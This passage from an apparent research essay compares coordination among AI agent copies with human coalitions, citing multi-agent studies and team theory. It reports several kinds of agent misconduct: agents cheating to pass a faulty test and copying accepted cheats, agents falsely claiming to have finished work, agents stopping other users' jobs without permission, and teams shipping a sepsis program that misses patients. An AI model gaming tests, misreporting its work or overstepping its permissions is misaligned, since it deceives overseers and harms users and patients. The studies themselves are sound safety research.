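The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the two sets of changes conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one case, the agents agreed exactly on which lines each would edit but still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

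Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and sorted them by cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work weren't happening.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent promised something and didn't do it, or claimed to have finished work that was missing.
- **Communication (26%).** Agents left questions unanswered or failed to pass on their plans.

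In the expectation failures, the message had arrived but the agent used the information poorly. A broken promise starts as a failure to do the work, but it also leaves the partner with false information that it can't check, because it has no access to the other copy of the code. The communication failures come closest to the obstacle in the theorems, but even there the agents had an open channel and didn't use it properly. A single planner with both feature descriptions would have avoided many of these failures, and the agents could have had the same information by sending each other their descriptions at the start.

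Training may help with expectation failures. Chen and colleagues added a component that gives each agent a running estimate of the hidden parts of the task and of its partner's next action. The component is trained on records of what happened, including facts the agents couldn't see at the time. It improved performance over ordinary training, most clearly in tasks with many turns.

### When the clues are split

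In the coding tasks, most of the difficulty is in combining the agents' work. Psychologists use a simpler test, called a hidden profile, to study how groups share information. The facts everyone has favour a wrong answer, and only the facts that members hold separately reveal the right one.

Suppose all three logs in the shop contain the same two signs of a faulty software update, and each log also contains a different sign of a failing disk. Each instance sees one log and counts two signs for the update and one for the disk, so all three wrongly vote for the update. Together, the logs contain two signs for the update and three for the disk. Asking any one instance repeatedly won't help, because it sees only one of the disk signs.

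*Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a benchmark of this kind with 65 tasks. The paper cites research which found that groups of people spend much more time discussing facts they all share than facts only one member has. According to *PerspectiveGap* (2026), teams of language models do much worse on HiddenBench than a single agent that has all the clues.

This gap alone doesn't show whether the agents failed to send the clues or failed to use them. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests 54 configurations in which data is divided among agents that must compute one correct answer from all of it. The agents worked out suitable communication patterns on their own but often failed to combine what they received, and their performance collapsed as tasks grew more complex and teams grew larger. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points to a social cause. In teams of four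 or five, discussion improved the answers less when agents kept their disagreement to themselves.

An instance may also miss a clue in its own material. *TeamGym* (2026) separates this problem from poor communication by running each task in three ways: one agent gets all the key facts, a team gets the same facts split among its members, or the team's members get long documents that contain their facts. The drop in performance from the first setup to the second measures the loss from poor communication, and the further drop in the third measures the loss from overlooked facts. The shop's instances would face both losses, since their clues are scattered through pages of logs.

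Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, tested the theorists' prediction that communication should bring a team closer to a single planner. Two simulated robots had to tidy a house, starting in different rooms with separate views. Some pairs couldn't talk, some had to give up an action to send a message, and others could attach messages to their actions without any cost. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were as follows:

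| Channel | Tasks completed | Both robots chose the same action | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| A message takes up an action | 53% | 2% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |

Talking stopped the robots from duplicating each other's work, but they completed fewer tasks because they often mentioned objects that neither robot had yet seen. These made up between 60% and 69% of the objects mentioned, and the models had either invented them or were guessing ahead. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür counted only mentions of objects that at least one robot had seen, the messages did bring the robots' understanding of the house closer together.

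These robots had a free communication channel, but their messages were full of errors, so they didn't gain the advantage that the theorems describe. The test used models from 2024, and newer ones probably refer to nonexistent objects less often.

### Responsibility that nobody holds

Stronger models don't always make better teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The study used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

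The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 have sepsis, so reaching 95% means treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

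Teams made a more dangerous choice than single agents, one that caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 with Opus 4.7, and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task therefore don't predict how a team of its copies will behave on another.

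Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice the missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. In a regression that also controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

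The same behaviour explains less of the gap on the news task. The labels for this behaviour could also be biased, because the language model that assigned them from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It did have to support each label with a quotation.

These failures come from how the manager divided the work. Every programmer could open all the shared files and run the whole program, so nothing was hidden from them. But each was responsible for only one part, and a programmer who never runs the finished program doesn't find out that it misses patients.

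More communication did not reliably solve the problem. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models, but having agents review one another's work was unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In planning terms, this made one agent responsible for the combined result of everyone's actions. On the sepsis task, teams organized this way caught 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams and did slightly better than single agents.

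### Cheating that spreads

If copies made mistakes independently, a large team could often outvote or correct those mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that the mistakes can be far from independent. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent had to solve a programming problem whose tests included a faulty one that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

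When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and this record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If four agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all four would cheat about once in 40,000 runs. But suppose one has cheated and the other three have seen its code accepted. If each of them then had a 94% chance of cheating, there would be an 83% chance that all three did, and a majority vote would approve the cheat.

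The agents all knew the rule, so they didn't lack information, but they seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Of 68 lone agents who had no teammates' work to copy but were told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they saw an empty record and weren't told this. When the record had entries, it also showed agents a way to pass the test, which probably explains why many copied cheats that it labelled as rejected.

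Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% after one round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating by the end. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

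Vaid tested teams of copies of one model but no mixed teams, so the results can't show whether cheating spreads faster among copies than among different models. The choice of model clearly matters. Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Copies share their model's tendency, so after a bad example, a team of them may all refuse to cheat or almost all start cheating at once.

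Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat themselves. These agents would probably have done better if the record had left out the rejected code, which a perfect planner would have ignored.

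## Human coalitions compared with many copies

Copies of a model that all work toward one goal avoid the coordination problems that come from conflicting aims, but still have those that come from having different information. People in a coalition usually have both kinds of problem. Copies have this advantage only if they share a goal, and copies that work for different users may not. Copies are also more likely than people to make the same mistake at the same time.

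### Costs that remain when everyone agrees

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams to study coordination without conflict. They defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2011). Radner (2018) places the theory between the study of individual decisions and game theory. Team members share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Pynadath and Tambe extended the theory to events that unfold over many steps.

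The two rescuers who lose 20 points if they split up can illustrate both kinds of shortfall. They average 6 points if they pool their signals and 0 if they can't, so separate information lowers their average by 6 points.

Now suppose the rescuers also have separate employers. One gives the first rescuer a 30-point bonus for checking the left door, and the other gives the second rescuer the same bonus for checking the right door. Each rescuer tries to maximize the team's score plus their own bonus. The first rescuer gets at least 10 points by going left, even if the two split up. Going right brings at most the 10 points for a joint rescue, and possibly much less. The first rescuer therefore always goes left and, by the same reasoning, the second always goes right. The team scores −20 every time, so the conflict lowers its score by another 20 points.

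Two copies with a common goal would avoid the 20-point loss but not the 6-point loss, which they could recover by exchanging signals. The rescuers with separate employers would split up even if they told each other everything.

### When payoffs differ

If each agent *i* has its own reward function, the Dec-POMDP becomes a partially observable stochastic game, and there may be no joint policy that is best for everyone. A planner can still look for an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone:

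*J*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ *J*ᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent *i* and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

Here *J*ᵢ is agent *i*'s expected reward and π₋ᵢ is the list of the other agents' policies. When the agents' rewards differ, the joint policy with the highest total reward may fail this condition, because some agent would do better by changing its own policy.

Differing payoffs also make messages less useful. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem about free communication assumes that no team member has private goals, so each can trust the others' reports. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies a firm where this assumption fails. The head office allocates resources using reports from the managers of separate units, and a manager who cares only about their own unit's profit may gain by sending false information.

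Suppose two units want the same spare server, which is worth 8 to the first and 5 to the second. If the head office gives it to whichever manager reports the higher value, both will exaggerate. Groves's solution is to pay each manager their own unit's profit plus the profit that the reports imply for the other units. If the first manager reports honestly, she gets 8. If she reports less than 5, the server goes to the second unit and she gets only 5.

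If the server were worth 3 to the first unit, its manager would get 5 by reporting honestly and 3 by exaggerating. Each manager therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports, and the head office needs no information beyond the reports. It can limit the expense by charging each manager a fee that doesn't depend on that manager's report.

Groves describes weaknesses in two more familiar pay schemes. Paying a wage only to people who make the right decisions requires the employer to know what the right decisions were. Sharing the profits requires much less information, but everyone then bears part of the loss from one person's bad decision. For example, if 100 employees share profits equally, someone whose extra work earns the firm $1,000 receives only $10 of it. Copies that share a goal don't need any of these schemes.

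### Contests between teams

Planning becomes harder in a different way when one team faces another. In *Competition Adds Complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk study games between two teams of equal size. They ask whether the first team has policies that give all its members a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does. When each team has at least two agents, this problem is complete for the class NEXP^NP, which contains the problems that a guess-and-check procedure can solve in exponential time given instant answers to NP questions. This class includes all of NEXP, but nobody has proved that it is larger.

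The extra power is needed because the first team's plan now has to work against every reply by the second team. A procedure can guess the first team's policies and then write out every course of events as a separate state, which makes the game exponentially larger. In this larger game, a reply by the second team is a table with one action for each observation, so deciding whether some reply defeats the plan is an NP problem.

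Goldsmith and Mundhenk use two tiling boards to prove that the problem is as hard as any in the class. The first team must fill the first board correctly, so that nobody can correctly fill the second board starting from the first board's last row. It gains 1 point for a correct first board, loses 1 if the second team fills the second board correctly, and gains 1 if the second team's first row doesn't match the first board's last row. If the second team can continue the tiling, the first team's total is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so it doesn't win. Otherwise, its total is above zero. Each side needs two agents because the proof relies on checking their answers against each other, as in the tiling proof for a single team. Goldsmith and Mundhenk leave open how hard the problem is for one agent against one, or for one against many.

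The theorem doesn't show that a human coalition has a harder planning problem than a team of copies. Members of a coalition have partly different aims, but they don't usually split into two teams that try to defeat each other. A team of copies that competes with another team also faces the harder problem, whether its opponents are people or AI systems.

### When people fail to pool what they know

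Even people who want the same thing often make poor use of what they collectively know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good points, a different two for each member. These groups could still have identified A as the best candidate by combining what they had read.

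Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion didn't correct the false impression. In one version, the share of people who preferred A fell from 25% before discussion to 20% after. All seven divided-information groups that chose A happened to start with at least two members who favoured it.

Later research found the same pattern. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the decisive facts were divided among them. Jarrett (2009) reports that another meta-analysis, of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, confirmed that groups tend to discuss mainly the facts that everyone already has.

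These results might partly reflect conflicting aims, since group members may have had different tastes in candidates. To rule this out, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid every group member $1 for each of the chosen candidate's good points and deducted 50 cents for each bad one. When groups had to rely on memory, they chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. When members could keep their information sheets, almost all the groups chose correctly, though this condition included only twelve group decisions.

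In a second experiment with fewer facts to remember, Lightle and colleagues calculated that groups would have found the best candidate about 75% of the time if they had shared everything they recalled, but they did so only 35% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from memory errors. When someone misremembers a fact, the others can correct it if everyone has read that fact, but not if only that person has. The corrections therefore favour the candidate whose good points everyone knows.

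Instances can reread their logs, so they should have less trouble with this kind of error, as long as the logs fit in their contexts. But people also fail because they give too much weight to evidence for their first preference. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that, for this reason, almost half of groups would choose wrongly even after exchanging every fact. It also describes an experiment in which 40% of groups succeeded when members discussed the facts before revealing their preferences, compared with 7% when they revealed them first. Teams of models also perform poorly on such tasks, but it is easy to tell every instance to report its evidence before its conclusion.

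### Large groups and the weakest link

People can also fail to coordinate when no facts are hidden at all. In a game that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested on groups of 14 to 16 people, each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without knowing the others' choices. A player's payoff in dollars is

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

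Each player gets $1.30 if all choose an effort of 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets $0.10. Every player does best when everyone chooses 7, but the lowest effort fell to 1 in every large group. Pairs who played together repeatedly usually reached 7.

The difference makes sense because raising effort by one step costs a player 10 cents and returns 20 cents only if everyone else has gone at least as high, so it is worth doing if the chance of that is above one half. With one partner, the player needs to be only 50% confident in that partner. With 14 others who choose independently, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each, because 0.95^14 is about one half. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, also traces the results to uncertainty about what others will do,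 and explains how players adapt to it over time.

Roberto Weber later showed that large groups can succeed if they grow slowly. He started with small groups that coordinated well and added a few people at a time, showing newcomers the group's history before they joined. Large groups formed this way regularly kept up a high effort, but groups whose newcomers hadn't seen the history failed.

Copies of a model can get the benefit of slow growth much faster, because an operator can put the same history into every instance's context, or instruct them all to choose 7 and tell them that the others have the same instruction. The lowest effort still depends on the least reliable instance.

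### Rules, prices and delegation

Human societies coordinate millions of people through institutions that reduce how much people need to plan together, rather than by solving anything like a Dec-POMDP for all of them. A rule such as driving on the right fixes part of everyone's policy in advance. Property rights reduce the number of ways one person's actions can affect another's. Delegation lets one person decide, so the others only have to report to that person and carry out the decision.

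Prices can reduce communication even further. Suppose a company has four servers to divide among three branches. The table gives the value of each additional server to each branch:

| Branch | First server | Second server | Third server |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| East | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| South | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The best allocation gives two servers to North and one each to the others, for a total value of 28. A central planner would need all nine numbers to find it. But if the company charges 4.5 per server, each branch can look at only its own row and buy the servers worth more than 4.5 to it, and the result is the same allocation.

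Someone still has to find the right price, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, two servers are available, one branch has a job worth 10 that needs both, and another has a job worth 6 that needs one. The best plan gives both servers to the first branch, but no single price per server leads to that plan. At any price up to 5, the branches together want three servers. Between 5 and 6, only the second branch buys one, and above 6 nobody buys any. The shop's conflict between restoring a backup and processing payments is similar because it also depends on how the actions combine.

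Large organizations have another way to save on communication. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) compares a team in which everyone has full information with one in which a central manager allocates resources using full information, but local managers make decisions using only local information. The local managers may lose little if the organization is large and its parts have independent needs, because total demand is then predictable. Suppose each branch is equally likely to need no servers or two. Four branches need four on average, but the total typically differs from that by two, or 50%. With 10,000 branches, the typical difference is only 1%. The advantage disappears if one event, such as a sudden rush of customers, affects all the branches at once.

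Teams of copies can use rules, prices and delegation too. For example, a manager instance can assign tasks, and an operator can charge instances for computing time from a limited budget. These methods help both people and copies avoid the hardest cases of the planning problem, though they don't make the general problem easier. Both can also settle for plans that are good enough.

### The case that copies organize better

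Several writers have argued that the ability to copy workers would give AI organizations a large advantage. In 2010, Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument about emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce a particular human brain. Emulations could copy themselves easily, and Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might help solve global coordination problems, but they might also be better able to override human values. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson similarly expected copies of one person to form clans whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders.

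Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to fully automated firms in a 2025 essay. A human company can't duplicate its best engineer or transfer everything its chief executive knows to a new manager. An automated firm could copy workers with all their skills and knowledge, and run many copies of its chief executive to follow the business in far more detail than a person can.

The table compares a coalition of people with a team of copies on six points that matter to this argument:

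| | People in a coalition | Copies working for one operator |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Partly shared | Usually the same, if the instructions are clear |
| Knowledge of partners' policies | From experience, roles and reputation | From shared weights and instructions, though models often predict themselves poorly |
| Bandwidth | Limited by how fast people talk and read | Much higher, but limited by what each instance can read and use |
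| Commitment | Contracts, laws and reputation | Instructions and software checks |
| Turnover | People leave and take knowledge with them | A new instance can start with a copy of another's context, but an upgrade may change every member at once |
| Variety of views | Different education and experience | Mostly the same habits and blind spots |

There is some evidence that large teams of models can be very productive. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many agents produced together. It also cites a study in which teams of agents staffing simulated consulting and software firms were more effective than single agents, though less aligned.

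The argument assumes that copies share a goal, but being identical doesn't guarantee this. Two exact copies of a selfish person would each want money for themselves. This is why Shulman's argument needs competition to favour copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves. Language models have a similar problem when every instance has the same instruction to do its best for its own user, because serving different users gives the instances different goals.

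Copying a chief executive also brings back the problem of divided information, because copying quickly spreads existing knowledge but doesn't combine what the copies learn afterwards. If a thousand copies each read the reports from a different division, they have different private observations and face a team's planning problem. They can avoid this by pooling what they read, but then each copy has to take in the others' summaries.

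### Copies that serve different people

Paliskara and colleagues tested what happens when each user has a separate agent. They ran up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios with a limited shared resource. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team in which each agent served one user. The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four of these settings:

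- **Computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams without messages.
- **Software release.** Four users wanted their changes to go into a release before a deadline. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 92%.
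- **Clinic.** Urgent patients needed appointments in a full calendar, so the agents had to move routine patients to other times.
- **Group bookings.** Users shared a food order, restaurant reservation or trip, and one of them made a special request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

In the computing task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from 4 to 16 users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

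These gaps don't measure the cost of conflicting aims alone, because the coordinator also had all the users' requests in one context. The clinic scenarios help to separate the two causes. In half of them, each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the rest, the facts arrived in two to five calls, so different agents could hold different facts about the same patient. The table gives the share of urgent cases that the system handled successfully, including finding a new time for the displaced patient:

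| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Facts split up: coordinator | Facts split up: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol team was only 4 percentage points behind the coordinator when each patient's facts were kept together and almost 36 points behind when they were split among agents, so most of its difficulty came from divided information. The Opus 5 team was 12 to 14 points behind in both cases, so divided information doesn't explain its gap. Its agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. For 80% of the patients the team failed in the split cases, one agent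 had all the necessary facts by the end.

In the group bookings, messages often arrived too late to help. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the special request, but the request was in its context when it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then met the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns of the same cases without the check.

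Better instructions removed much of the disadvantage in other settings. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% after every agent received a stricter booking procedure and an instruction to act on facts from other callers. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%, but it didn't have the new instructions. In the computing task, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value let the Claude teams outperform the coordinator with 4 and 8 users, but not with 16. These remedies work when one operator can set rules for all the agents, but agents from different companies may have no such operator.

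### Mistakes that coincide

Even copies that share a goal lose one benefit of working in a group. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The chance that a majority is right is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

which is about 98%. If all 101 judges always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and asking 100 of them adds nothing to asking one.

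Real copies fall between always giving the same answer and judging independently. If they all give one common answer half of the time and judge independently the other half, the majority is right about 79% of the time. People's errors aren't independent either, since colleagues may have the same training or read the same misleading report. But people from different backgrounds are less likely to share every blind spot. An operator can get some of the same benefit by mixing different models.

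Giving copies different inputs can help when they need to divide up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no extra number in their prompts, 5.12 when all the agents received the same number, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number. Gemini also did best with different numbers, but Haiku agents made the same choice in every condition. Different numbers can spread copies across tasks, but they don't give the copies the independent knowledge that a varied group of people may have.

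People can also use AI to coordinate better. A model can collect evidence from each member of a group before anyone reveals a preference, keep a record that nobody has to memorize, and combine reports that would take a person days to read. A group of researchers with a limited computing budget could also send all their requests to one agent. In tests by Paliskara and colleagues, a single agent did much better than separate agents.

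Researchers who share an agent still have reasons to exaggerate how important their own jobs are. The tests couldn't measure this problem because they took each job's true value from the priority its user stated. If users exaggerated, the agent would need either a way to check their claims or a payment rule like Groves's that makes honesty worthwhile.
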